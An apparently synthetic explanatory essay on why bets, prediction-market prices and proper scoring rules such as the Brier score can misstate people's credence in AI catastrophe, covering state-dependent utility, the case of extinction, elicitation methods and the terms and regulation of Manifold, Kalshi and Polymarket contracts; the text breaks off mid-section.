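# Why bets, markets and scored forecasts may misprice catastrophic AI outcomes

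## How a payment can reveal a belief

Prediction markets, private wagers, forecasting tournaments and ordinary financial markets all tie payments to future events, and economists and statisticians use them to infer how probable people think those events are. A prediction market sells contracts that pay out if, for example, a particular candidate wins an election. A forecasting tournament rewards people, in money or points, for accurate probabilities. Stock, bond and option prices also provide evidence of what people expect, since investors pay less for a share when they expect the company to fail. In every case, the aim is to infer a person's credence, which is the probability they actually assign to an event and may differ from the one they report or trade on.

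Bets, markets and scored forecasts were developed for subjects such as weather, elections and interest rates. A catastrophe caused by AI raises a problem that those subjects rarely do, because it may leave nobody to pay or collect, or make money worth far more or far less than it is today. People still use market prices as evidence about AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish take low real interest rates (interest after inflation) as a sign that investors do not expect transformative AI within ten years. The Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025) argues that asset prices show what people with "skin in the game" believe. The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have often challenged people who fear AI to bet on it, a challenge taken up in *You can't really bet on doom*. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen urges them to buy put options,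 contracts that pay when share prices fall.

### A contract that pays one dollar

Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and pays $1 if an event happens by a certain date and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the event is 40% likely expects to get 40 cents back on average, so buying looks profitable. A trader who thinks it is 20% likely would rather sell. Each trade shows whether the trader thinks the probability is above or below 30%, and the price moves until buyers and sellers balance. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) gives the customary reading that a price of $0.30 is a forecast of 30%. The two big public exchanges for such contracts, Kalshi and Polymarket, now handle billions of dollars a month, according to Asterisk (2026), and newspapers quote their prices as odds. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that the Polymarket odds of inflation reaching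 2.8% had passed 90%.

The balancing price can differ substantially from the average credence. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) considered traders who each stake a fixed budget on whichever side offers the better expected return. If the contract for the event costs 75 cents, the contract against it costs 25 cents. The exchange issues the two in equal numbers, so three quarters of all the money must be spent on the contract for the event. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, this means that 75% of traders hold a credence above 75%, but the average credence could be anywhere between about 56% and 94%. Manski's example was a real contract on Saddam Hussein losing power by June 2003, which cost 75 cents in October 2002.

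Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered with traders who are more cautious. These have logarithmic utility: an extra dollar is worth less to them the richer they are, in inverse proportion to their wealth. Such a trader buys

number of contracts = wealth × (credence − price) ÷ [price × (1 − price)],

where a negative number means selling. Purchases and sales must cancel across the market. If wealth and belief are unrelated, they cancel exactly when the price equals the average credence. If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the price is an average that gives each credence a weight in proportion to wealth. Wolfers and Zitzewitz then tried other attitudes to risk and found that the gap between price and average credence was usually within a percentage point, as long as credences did not spread too widely. That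 is reassuring for an election. It is a little less so for a catastrophe, since the gap was largest for prices near zero and one.

Their result also explicitly assumes that the event changes a trader's wealth only through the contract itself. Most of the problems with applying the result to AI come from this assumption.

### The Brier score

A forecaster can also be paid directly, without a market. The usual method goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that a badly chosen scoring system tempts forecasters to study the system instead of the weather, and to predict something other than what they expect. His remedy was to score a stated probability by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not.

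In its modern form the forecaster reports a probability y and receives 1 − (1 − y)² if the event occurs and 1 − y² if it does not. Let p be the forecaster's credence. The payment the forecaster expects is then

p × [1 − (1 − y)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − y²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (y − p)².

The report y appears only in the last term, a penalty that is zero when y = p and grows as y moves away from p in either direction, so reporting one's true credence gives the highest expected payment. Someone with a credence of 10% expects 0.91 from reporting 10% and 0.9036 from reporting 2%. The incentive is weak, especially for rare events. A person who believes in a 1% chance and reports zero loses, on average, one ten-thousandth of the maximum payment.

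Brier illustrated his score with ten forecasts of rain. His version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", and lower scores are better. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and one who said 20% every time would have scored 0.44. The actual forecasts distinguished wet occasions from dry ones rather well and scored 0.19.

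Statisticians now call any such formula a proper scoring rule. It pays forecasters so that anyone who values each unit of payment equally in every outcome does best by reporting their credence. There are infinitely many such rules. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses Brier's rule, while Metaculus uses a logarithmic one, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

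The guarantee holds when forecasters are paid by score, but not when prizes go to the top of the ranking. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters with credences of 80% and 90% who compete for a single prize. If both are honest, the one at 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports something above 90%, she wins whenever the event happens, which raises her chance of winning to 80% by her own estimate.

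Scoring a forecast is equivalent to selling the forecaster contracts. A Brier report of y gives the forecaster what they would get by buying $1 contracts at every price from zero up to y, at a rate of 0.02 contracts for each cent of price, apart from an amount that the report cannot change. A sensible buyer stops when the price reaches their credence, because above that the contract no longer seems worth buying. Wang and Pfeiffer describe the general result, a one-to-one match between strictly proper scoring rules and the pricing formulas of automated prediction markets. Anything that changes what the contract's dollar is worth to its owner will therefore distort the score too.

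### What both methods take for granted

The calculations above work only if people can observe whether the event occurred, somebody is left to pay and somebody to collect, and a dollar is worth the same to its owner either way. Rain meets these conditions. Everybody can see whether it fell, the Weather Bureau is still there the next morning to pay, and a dollar buys as much on a wet day as on a dry one.

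The last condition can fail without any catastrophe. A farmer who loses the harvest in a dry summer needs a dollar more in that summer than in a good one, so will pay more than the fair price for a contract that pays out in a drought. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, show that an expert's other stakes in an event can affect the probability a questioner elicits, and they examine lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. Suppose a homeowner thinks a fire has one chance in 500 and pays $900 for $300,000 of fire insurance, a price that corresponds to a chance of 1.5 in 500. This is not irrational, as Cochrane (2001) explains in *Asset Pricing*, because the cheque comes when the owner has just lost a house. But anyone who read the premium as the owner's credence would overestimate that credence.

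### Belief times the worth of money

Financial economists have a vocabulary for keeping the two ingredients apart. The state price of an outcome is today's price of one dollar delivered only if that outcome occurs. Cochrane gets at it through an investor's ordinary choices. The investor goes on buying an asset until the satisfaction lost by spending one more dollar today equals the satisfaction expected from the payoff later. The satisfaction from one more dollar is its marginal utility, which falls as people grow richer. Divide marginal utility in a future outcome by marginal utility today, multiply by a factor for impatience, and the result is the stochastic discount factor. ("Stochastic" only means that it differs from one outcome to another.) Then

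state price = probability × stochastic discount factor.

Ross (2015), in *The Recovery Theorem*, states the same identity for the market as a whole and calls the second term the pricing kernel.

Take an investor who looks ten years ahead and sees two possible outcomes: a 90% chance that life goes on normally and a 10% chance of a disaster that cuts consumption to a third of its normal level. With logarithmic utility, a dollar in the disaster is worth three times as much as a dollar in the normal outcome. This ratio is the relative value of money, w. Let the stochastic discount factor be 0.8 in the normal outcome, so that it is 2.4 in the disaster. The state prices are

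- normal: 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 cents,
- disaster: 0.1 × 2.4 = 24 cents.

An investor who buys both claims pays 96 cents and gets a dollar whatever happens, so a safe bond that pays a dollar must also cost 96 cents. Dividing each state price by 96 cents rescales the two to sum to one and gives the risk-neutral probabilities, 75% and 25%. These follow all the formal rules of probability, and they would equal the investor's credences if a dollar were worth the same to them in both states. Here it is not, so a credence of 10% produces a risk-neutral probability of 25%. When a prediction market's "yes" and "no" contracts together cost a dollar, their prices are already risk-neutral probabilities. A forecaster who values money the same way as the investor, and is paid by the Brier score, would also do best to report 25%.

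Risk-neutral odds equal credence odds multiplied by w, the value of a dollar after the event relative to a dollar otherwise. If w is 3, a credence of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, gives risk-neutral odds of 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. But a risk-neutral probability of 25% also fits a credence of 25% if w is 1, or a credence of 62.5% if w is one fifth, so the price alone reveals little about the credence. QuantEcon's *The Recovery Theorem*, an online lecture on Ross's work, describes risk-neutral probabilities as a blend of investors' beliefs and their attitudes toward risk.

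### Three kinds of outcome

Fires, droughts and recessions make money scarcer, so w is above one and prices exaggerate the danger, as in the insurance example. AI could bring about outcomes in which prices do not exaggerate the danger.

A void outcome is a catastrophe after which a payment cannot be collected or spent. The clearest case is human extinction caused by AI systems that escape control. A dollar is then worth nothing, so w is zero. The seller of a contract on extinction keeps the buyer's money in every future where anyone survives, so a seller who cares only about money will accept any price above zero, while a buyer has no financial reason to pay anything.

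A survivable disaster is the fire-insurance case on a larger scale. People become much poorer, but courts still enforce contracts and money stays in use. For example, a wave of AI-run cyberattacks could wreck power grids and supply chains and cause a long depression while banks and exchanges keep working.

An abundance outcome is a future so rich that an extra dollar is worth almost nothing to its owner. For instance, AI systems might take over most labour and research and multiply incomes many times. This outcome belongs here, though it is not a catastrophe, because it is one of the main things investors might expect from AI and because money loses value in it, as in the void case but for the opposite reason.

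Throughout the table, the investor's credence is 10% and the discount factor in the normal outcome is 0.8. Only the nature of the outcome changes. In the abundance case, incomes are five times the normal level.

| Outcome with a credence of 10% | w | State price | Risk-neutral probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money keeps its normal worth | 1 | 8 cents | 10% |
| Survivable disaster | 3 | 24 cents | 25% |
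| Abundance | 0.2 | 1.6 cents | 2.2% |
| Void | 0 | 0 cents | 0% |

The price therefore overstates the probability of a survivable disaster and understates that of abundance or extinction. For a void outcome, the price would be zero however likely the buyer thought it was. The safe bond also changes in price, from 96 cents when the possible outcome is the disaster to about 74 cents when it is abundance and about 72 cents when it is extinction. A cheaper bond means a higher interest rate, and Chow and colleagues use this relationship to argue that explosive growth and extinction risk should both push real interest rates up.

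Real questions seldom separate survivable disasters from extinction. Suppose a contract pays on "an AI catastrophe" and a trader's credence in that is 10%, of which 8 points are for a survivable disaster and 2 for extinction. With the same values of w, the risk-neutral probability is 21%. For a trader with the two shares reversed, it is about 6%. Both traders think a catastrophe is equally likely, but the one more worried about extinction would pay less than a third as much for the contract.

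The value of w also differs between people. An AI boom could mean abundance for someone who owns shares in the companies behind it and a survivable disaster for someone who lives on wages, owns nothing and loses their job. If both trade, the price reflects their situations as well as their beliefs, and under the wealth weighting that Wolfers and Zitzewitz derived, the shareholder's situation and beliefs will count for more.

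## What a forecaster reports when money changes value

The investor who gave a disaster a 10% chance, and would value a dollar three times as much if it happened, did best under the Brier score by reporting 25%. That figure came from state prices. Starting instead from the forecaster's choice of what to report gives a formula for any credence and any w, and shows why switching to another scoring rule does not help.

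### The best report

Let p be the forecaster's credence in a catastrophe and y the probability they report. A dollar is worth w in the catastrophe for every 1 it is worth otherwise, and the payment is too small to change that. Under the Brier score, the forecaster then wants the y that maximises

p × w × [1 − (1 − y)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − y²].

A small increase in y raises the first part at a rate of 2pw(1 − y) and lowers the second at a rate of 2(1 − p)y. At the best report the two rates are equal, which gives

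y = pw ÷ (pw + 1 − p).

The odds a forecaster reports are w times the odds they believe, the same rule that earlier linked credences to risk-neutral probabilities.

The logarithmic rule pays ln y if the event happens and ln(1 − y) if it does not, give or take a constant, so the forecaster maximises pw × ln y + (1 − p) × ln(1 − y). The gain from a slightly higher y is now pw ÷ y and the loss is (1 − p) ÷ (1 − y). These are equal at y = pw ÷ (pw + 1 − p), the same report as before. This result holds for any proper scoring rule. Dividing the forecaster's expected reward by pw + 1 − p, which the report cannot change, gives the expected score of someone who values money equally in both outcomes and has a credence of pw ÷ (pw + 1 − p). A proper scoring rule makes that credence this person's best report, so it is also the forecaster's best report.

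| w | Best report with a credence of 1% | With a credence of 10% | With a credence of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 7.7 | 7.2% | 46% | 89% |

A w of 0.1 fits someone with logarithmic utility who becomes ten times richer. A w of 7.7 fits someone whose consumption falls by 40% and who values a dollar in inverse proportion to the fourth power of consumption, since 1 ÷ 0.6⁴ is about 7.7. Economists try to estimate such figures for real disasters from stock and option prices.

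When a question covers several kinds of catastrophe, w is an average over them, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. It also depends on the average value of a dollar across the futures without a catastrophe, weighted the same way. Suppose a dollar would be worth 3 in a catastrophe, but the forecaster thinks half of the other futures are abundant ones where it is worth only 0.2, and it is worth 1 in the rest. The average dollar without a catastrophe is then worth 0.6, so w is 5 instead of 3, and a forecaster with a credence of 10% reports 36%. Someone who expects AI to bring either abundance or catastrophe will therefore overstate the risk of a survivable catastrophe by more than someone who expects either catastrophe or business as usual.

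### One report, many credences

A report, like a price, is consistent with many credences, depending on w. The odds for the forecaster's credence equal the reported odds divided by w, so a report of 10% implies a credence of 53% if w is 0.1 and 1.4% if w is 7.7.

Economists call utility state-dependent when the same money is worth different amounts to a person in different outcomes. They call the resulting difficulty the identification problem. Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage discussed it in an exchange of letters. Savage, who had built the standard theory for deducing a person's probabilities from their choices among bets, admitted that the problem was serious but said he would put up with it for lack of a better theory.

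*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas 2022) adapts the example in those letters. A man is paralysed by a neurological illness, and his wife privately believes he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it. Anyone who ignores the difference in what money is worth to her will conclude that she is 90% sure he will recover. If she were paid according to the Brier score, she would also report 90%. Both results are consistent with her 10% belief if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers. But his employer, who will extend his contract only if recovery is more than 80% likely, would be misled into extending it.

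Changing the payment scheme cannot fix this, as Tsakas shows in a short proof. Any scheme amounts to a menu of bets, one for each report a person could make. A person with a credence of 10% and a w of 9 ranks those bets in the same order as a person with a credence of 50% and a w of 1, because credence odds times w equal 1 for both. A scheme that rewards honest reports would have to make the first person prefer the bet for "10%" and the second prefer the bet for "50%", which is impossible when their rankings are identical.

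Some early theorists replied that this does not matter, because every combination of credence and w that fits a person's choices predicts the same future choices. Those predictions are enough for an insurer who only wants to know how many policies will sell, but they don't help someone who consults a forecaster to find out how likely the event is.

Inconsistent bets sometimes reveal this problem. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs*, imagines a husband whose wife faces an operation that he thinks is as likely to kill her as to cure her. If she lives, he values money in proportion to the amount, and if she dies, in proportion to its square root. For a $100 prize, he would rather bet on an event with a 10% chance that can happen only if she lives (worth 10 to him) than on her death (worth 5). For a $9 prize, he would rather bet on her death (1.5 against 0.9). A questioner could find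 this inconsistency by varying the stakes. When w is the same at all stakes, however, the bets are consistent, so varying the stakes would not reveal the problem.

Changing the currency works much like changing w. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2011), in *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions*, examine how the units used to settle a loss affect which decision looks best. Suppose a forecaster thinks a disaster is 10% likely, and that if it happens, euros would keep their value while dollars would lose half of theirs against the euro. The forecaster does best by reporting 10% if paid in euros and 5.3% if paid in dollars. Euros give the right answer only because they keep their value, which is an assumption about w, and no currency would keep its value in an extinction.

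### Paying in lottery tickets

Risk aversion also distorts reports, even when the event affects the forecaster only through the payment. Suppose a forecaster has no other income, gets satisfaction that rises with the square root of the payment, and believes the event has a 10% chance. Under the Brier score, the forecaster does best by reporting about 17%, because the higher report narrows the gap between the payments in the two outcomes.

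Economists have a good remedy, which is to reward the forecaster with a chance of winning a fixed prize instead of money. A score of 0.91, for example, becomes a 91% chance of winning $100. Fortnow and Sami (2018), in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules*, credit Allen with describing the method in 1987. Because the forecaster either wins the prize or doesn't, cautious and reckless people both want the highest chance of winning, and both do best by reporting 10%. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, tested the method on forecasts after finding that it reliably made laboratory subjects neutral about risk when the probabilities were known. It works less well in markets. Fortnow and Sami note that if traders come one after another and each improves on the last one's forecast, a lottery scheme of this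 kind makes the expected profit per trader shrink exponentially as the number of traders grows.

Paying in lottery tickets doesn't remove the effect of w. If the $100 prize is worth w times as much in the catastrophe, the forecaster's expected satisfaction is pw times the chance of winning in the catastrophe plus (1 − p) times the chance of winning otherwise. This is the same expression as before, with chances of winning in place of scores, so the best report is still pw ÷ (pw + 1 − p). The forecaster reports 25% if w is 3, and 0% if the catastrophe is extinction, because w is then 0.

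A simpler method replaces scores with a choice between a prize if the event occurs and the same prize with a known chance q. The questioner looks for the q at which the person is indifferent. *Explaining the BDM*, a guide for experimenters, traces this method to Grether in 1981 and its formal study to Karni in 2009. The bet on the event is worth p × w. The known lottery can pay off whether or not the event occurs, so it is worth q × (pw + 1 − p). The two are equal when q is pw ÷ (pw + 1 − p), so this method has the same distortion.

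Kadane and colleagues, in a chapter that reprints a 1988 article by Kadane and Robert Winkler, explain that lotteries elicit an expert's credence however cautious the expert is, provided the expert has no other stake in the event. Scoring rules, and promissory notes that pay a fixed sum if the event occurs, need the payments to be very small as well. If the expert is cautious and also has a stake in the event, all three can fail. They find that even a large stake doesn't distort the answers of an expert who values each extra dollar equally, whether rich or poor. That helps with a forecaster who owns shares in AI companies and might lose them, but not with extinction, after which a dollar is worthless to everyone.

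### Attempts to recover the credence

Economists and statisticians have looked for ways around the identification problem for more than half a century. Their proposals add either an assumption about w or information beyond ordinary bets.

Jaffray and Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable*, consider a person whose wealth depends on the event in ways the questioner cannot see, such as a forecaster with a private portfolio of AI shares. One of their procedures assumes that there is a limit to how much satisfaction money can bring. The questioner raises the stakes until they dwarf whatever the person already owns, and the probabilities inferred from the person's choices approach their credence. The other procedure works out the hidden wealth from the person's choices before asking about probabilities. Karni (1999), in *Elicitation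 of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, also uses ever larger payments, for people who value money differently depending on the outcome. Tsakas objects that such payments must be either ruinously expensive or imaginary, and that in many cases people care about the outcome directly and not through hidden wealth. Neither approach works for a void outcome such as extinction, because a billion dollars would then be worth as little as one dollar, and there is no hidden wealth whose discovery would change this.

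Other proposals ask people about imagined situations. A questioner might ask how much you would pay for a contract that delivers a dollar in a depression if you knew that a depression had exactly a 50% chance. Someone who says 75 cents has a w of 3. If the same person will pay 25 cents for that contract in real life, their credence must be 10%. A scheme by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler works roughly this way, as does an earlier one that they proposed with Karl Vind. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) compares the two. The earlier scheme depends on an arbitrary probability that the questioner picks, so it does not guarantee a unique answer, while a developed version of the later scheme does. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane suggested in 1990 that people could compare a lottery in one outcome with a lottery in another. All these proposals assume that people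 can say accurately what they would want in situations they are only imagining. Baccelli thinks that some such step is unavoidable, and that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond actual choices.

Imagining a given probability for a void outcome correctly shows that w is zero, but doesn't reveal the person's credence. The person would pay nothing today for a dollar after extinction, and would still pay nothing if told that extinction was 50% likely. Savage's theory calls such an event null, meaning that swapping any payment in that event for any other makes no difference to the person, and gives it a probability of zero. Someone who thinks extinction is 60% likely will therefore make the same choices among bets on it as someone who rules it out.

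Jacques Drèze took another approach in the early 1960s by considering people who can affect what happens. A person who pays today to lower the chance of extinction reveals something about how likely they think it is, which no bet payable afterwards can do. But the payment reflects that credence multiplied by how much the person minds extinction. To separate the two, the questioner would need a comparison, such as what the same person pays to avoid a deadly risk of known size. Karni's later papers, from 2011 on, combine this influence over events with signals that the person receives before choosing. The prevailing view is that the problem is solvable only when people have such influence, though Baccelli (2019) disputes this in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*.

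The newest proposal keeps ordinary bets but changes what they are about. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, returns to the paralysed man and supposes he is unknowingly in a trial of a new drug. His wife knows he had a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo, but not which he got. The questioner asks her how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he does not, then pays her according to the score of whichever answer applies. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which pill he took, so a dollar is worth the same to her either way and she has reason to answer honestly.

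Say she answers 80% and 40%. Only one chance of recovery fits these answers, because

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%.

So she gives him a 25% chance of recovering, counting the possibility that he got the drug. Of that, 20 points come from cases where he got the drug and 5 from cases where he got the placebo. The placebo group is half of all cases, so her credence that he recovers without the drug is 5 in 50, or 10%, which couldn't be read off the insurance price. The method needs a proxy that has known odds and is connected to the outcome, and whose result doesn't matter to the person once the outcome is known. One possible result, like the placebo, must also leave the original belief unchanged. Only the connection can be tested, but a questioner can choose a proxy that makes the other conditions plausible, so the method does solve the problem for survivable disasters.

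For extinction, the method can use only one of its two questions, since nobody can collect on an answer that applies only after extinction. The remaining question gives only a lower limit on the probability of extinction. Suppose a proxy has known odds of 50%, and a forecaster gives it 52% if humanity survives. The chance of survival can then be no higher than 50 ÷ 52, or about 96%, so the forecaster must think extinction is at least about 4% likely. It would be hard to find a proxy with agreed odds that is so closely connected to extinction. If the connection is weak, the conditional answer stays close to 50% and the limit is close to zero.

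### Small stakes, honesty and reputation

Most forecasters earn little or nothing from any one question, and many would be embarrassed to report a number they did not believe. So perhaps they say what they think, and hardly any of them act on the incentive the formula describes.

Shrinking the payments does not change the best report, but it does weaken the temptation to misreport. If the questioner divides every payment by a thousand, both halves of the forecaster's expected reward shrink by the same factor, so the same y is still best. With a Brier score that pays up to $100, a forecaster who thinks extinction is 10% likely gives up 90 cents on average by saying so instead of saying zero. Many people would pay 90 cents to avoid a lie. If the forecaster thinks extinction is 50% likely, honesty costs $12.50. For a 10% credence in a disaster with a w of 7.7, it costs about $22, measured by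 what a dollar is normally worth.

The objection therefore has some force, especially for low credences in extinction. But a forecaster who is honest in that case is honest despite the payment, which neither rewards the truth nor encourages anyone to work harder at finding it. Baccelli distinguishes a direct approach, which asks people what they believe, from a betting approach, meant partly to make sure that they would act on those beliefs. For extinction, the betting approach amounts to asking people directly while giving them a small incentive to answer zero.

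How far money pulls a report below the forecaster's credence depends on how much the forecaster minds lying. Consider a toy model in which this discomfort grows with the square of the gap between report and credence, as the Brier penalty does. If a forecaster with a 10% credence in extinction gives the discomfort the same weight as the money, the best report is 5.3%, about half their credence. If they give the discomfort nine times as much weight, it is 9.1%.

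Unlike honesty, a reputation for accuracy is a reward that comes later. A forecaster who gives extinction a high probability gets no credit if it happens, because no one is left to give it, and gets a bad score if it doesn't. In the formula, reputation works like a second currency whose w is also zero. In a survivable disaster, reputation could gain or lose value, since people might honour those who had warned them or might be too busy surviving to look up old forecasts.

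There is also evidence that people who compete for standing do not simply report what they think. Witkowski and colleagues note that payment by proper score is rare outside laboratories, and that forecasters usually compete for rank. In the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, the top 2% won the title of "superforecaster" and a paid trip to a conference. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results said he had modelled the other entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. On a question about extinction, this strategy leads to a forecast of zero, because people can read the rankings only if extinction did not happen, and in that case the lowest forecast scores best.

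Some rewards come immediately from the people who read the forecast, and these depend on neither w nor the truth. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a weather forecaster who is related to the owner of a banquet hall. If the mayor will move a ceremony indoors when rain seems likely, the forecaster has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Similarly, someone who wants strict AI laws has a reason to overstate the probability of catastrophe, and someone who wants none has a reason to understate it. Boutilier proposes an extra payment that cancels the expert's interest in the decision. For cases where the decision maker knows that interest only roughly, Boutilier derives limits on how far the expert's report can differ from their belief.

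### Putting a range on the credence

The same approach works for w. If only its limits are known, they still put limits on the credence. A questioner with a good estimate of w can correct for it in two ways. One is to pay 1 ÷ w times as much in the catastrophe, so that each unit of score is worth the same in both outcomes. If w is 0.1, that means ten times the normal payment, and if w is zero, no payment is large enough. The other is to leave the payments alone and divide the reported odds of catastrophe by w afterwards. *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* does something similar for caution about risk, estimating people's risk attitudes and beliefs together in a controlled experiment and using the attitudes to adjust the beliefs.

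To estimate w for a survivable disaster, the questioner can ask forecasters what they would pay for a dollar in a disaster of stated probability, as in the depression example. The answers will differ with the forecasters' wealth and jobs. The questioner also needs to estimate the share of the risk that is void, meaning extinction. Suppose a forecaster reports 5% for "an AI catastrophe", and w is 3 for a catastrophe that people survive. The probability the forecaster believes depends heavily on how much of the risk is extinction.

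| Share of the catastrophe risk that is extinction | Average w | Credence behind a report of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.7% |
| Half | 1.5 | 3.4% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 8.1% |
| 99% | 0.03 | 64% |

In every row, a survivable disaster is about 1.75% as likely as no catastrophe. The questioner can learn only that ratio from the paid report, even when they know exactly what a dollar would be worth. For the probability of extinction, they have to rely on the forecaster's unpaid answer. It is better to ask about extinction and survivable disaster separately, and pay only for the answer about survivable disaster, than to pay for a single answer that combines them.

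If the only answer available mixes probability with the value of money, it makes sense to report a range. Suppose a dollar in a survivable disaster is worth w times its normal value, where w could be between 1.5 and 7.7, and extinction makes up 50% to 80% of the risk. A report of 5% then fits credences from about 1.3% to 15%. Averaging the ends into a single figure would be misleading, because the range comes from ignorance about w, not from noise that would cancel out over many forecasters. Forecasters who all expect money to be worthless will all err in the same direction.

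For a question about extinction alone, w is zero for money and later reputation, so only honesty keeps the report above zero. If no other incentives affect the forecaster, their credence is at least as high as the number they report. How much higher it could be depends on how much they value honesty. In the toy model, a report of 5% comes from a credence of 5.5% if honesty has nine times the weight of money, and from a credence of 9.5% if the two have equal weight. If honesty has no weight, the forecaster reports zero whatever they believe, so a report of zero is compatible with any credence.

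## Reading the price of a prediction-market contract

A forecaster paid by score does best to report zero for extinction, whatever they believe. Contracts on extinction nevertheless trade well above zero. On Manifold, a site where anyone can open a market and trade in play money called mana, James Dillard's biggest market in *Manifold Creator* is on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100. In June 2026 it stood at 14%, with 814 traders and 4.2 million mana traded. One of James Bills's markets in *Manifold Creator* covers the same event before 2060 and stood at 12%, with 209 traders. How much we can infer about anyone's credence from such a price depends first on the terms of the contract.

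### What the contract pays on

Manifold also has a contract on human extinction from any cause, which resolves to No if at least one biological human is alive on 1 January 2030. Otherwise it should resolve to Yes, but the creator admits in the comments that they can't promise to do this. They describe one scenario in which traders could collect on Yes. If everybody had moved their minds onto computers, no biological humans would remain, but Manifold might still be running. Someone who cares only about mana should therefore price Yes by the chance of this scenario.

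The price of a contract on mass death can understate the risk, even though some people could survive to be paid. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which requires the deaths to fall within three months, stood at 5% in March 2025. In a comment under it, a user who is apparently the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that in most cases where this happens, AI kills everyone. The contract can pay only if AI kills more than 5% of people and Manifold still settles contracts. Suppose a trader thinks such an event is 10% likely, including a 9% chance of extinction. Yes pays in 1% of futures and No in 90%, so even with no other distortions the trader values Yes at 1 in 91, or 1.1%.

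Some contracts exclude extinction. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* resolves to N/A if AI has killed everyone, so traders need to consider only futures in which humanity survives. They put 33% on an "AI winter" (a long slump in AI progress), 27% on a benign superintelligence, 17% on an international moratorium and 23% on other reasons. These can be traders' honest estimates of why humanity would survive, but they don't measure how likely survival is.

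Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* has the opposite condition, so nobody would be alive to apply its rule. The title allows for several organisations, but the main rule picks the one whose system was most responsible, so the prices ought to add up to about 100%. The thirteen options add up to 365%, with Anthropic at 55% and OpenAI at 48%. If the contract were sure to settle on one of them, a trader could buy one No share in each option for a total of 9.35 mana and collect 12. Only nine people had traded, so neglect explains part of the discrepancy, but traders also have little to gain from correcting a contract that depends on everyone being dead.

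### Who would settle it

On Manifold, the person who opened a market usually decides the outcome, and that person may have died in the catastrophe. Real-money exchanges have more detailed procedures. Under Kalshi's Rule 6.3, as amended in 2024, the exchange sets a fair split of the money between the two sides when missing data or another problem makes the outcome impossible to determine. That might happen in a disaster that shut down statistical offices but left the exchange running. A buyer who expects such a split to pay 50 cents instead of a dollar will bid half as much for Yes. Settlement can also depend on an outside source. Kalshi relies on *The New York Times* to settle its contract on whether a leading AI company will pause its research for safety reasons before 2027.

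Polymarket leaves disputes to a vote by holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, citing a friend who tried being a voter, claims that buying control of this vote would cost far less than the sums that depend on it. The claim is hearsay, but if traders believe it, they will bid less for any contract whose outcome people might dispute.

The same problem applies to any event that would stop the exchange from paying. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias points out that no prediction market can estimate the chance that terrorists will destroy its servers, that a new law will forbid its payouts, or that it will go bankrupt.

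### What US law allows

US law lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, forbid registered exchanges to list a contract it finds contrary to the public interest if the contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity that is illegal under federal or state law, or something similar. The CFTC's Rule 40.11, adopted in 2011, goes further and bans contracts in the named categories outright, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). In practice the agency has still judged them case by case, and in June 2026 it proposed to write that approach into the rule. Under the proposal, contracts on war, terrorism or assassination would be "highly likely" to fail the public-interest test. The law firm Cahill notes that the proposal has no legal effect until the CFTC publishes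 a final rule.

Death is not on the list. The list would clearly cover a contract on a pandemic that terrorists engineered with AI. It might or might not cover one on an AI system that escaped its developers' control, depending on whether the system's conduct counted as illegal activity. Under the proposal, unclear resolution criteria also count against any contract the list covers, and the criteria for a contract on extinction would be unclear.

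An exchange could still list such a contract. Exchanges can certify their own contracts without prior approval, and by June 2026 the CFTC's current leadership had not opened any reviews under Rule 40.11. But the exchange would risk a dispute with the CFTC, whose staff reminded exchanges in March 2026 of the agency's power over these subjects, as Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer* recounts.

### The cost of locking money up

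Suppose an exchange listed a contract on extinction within four years. The exchange issues one Yes share and one No share for every dollar it receives, and holds the dollar until the contract settles. It pays no interest, while a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere.

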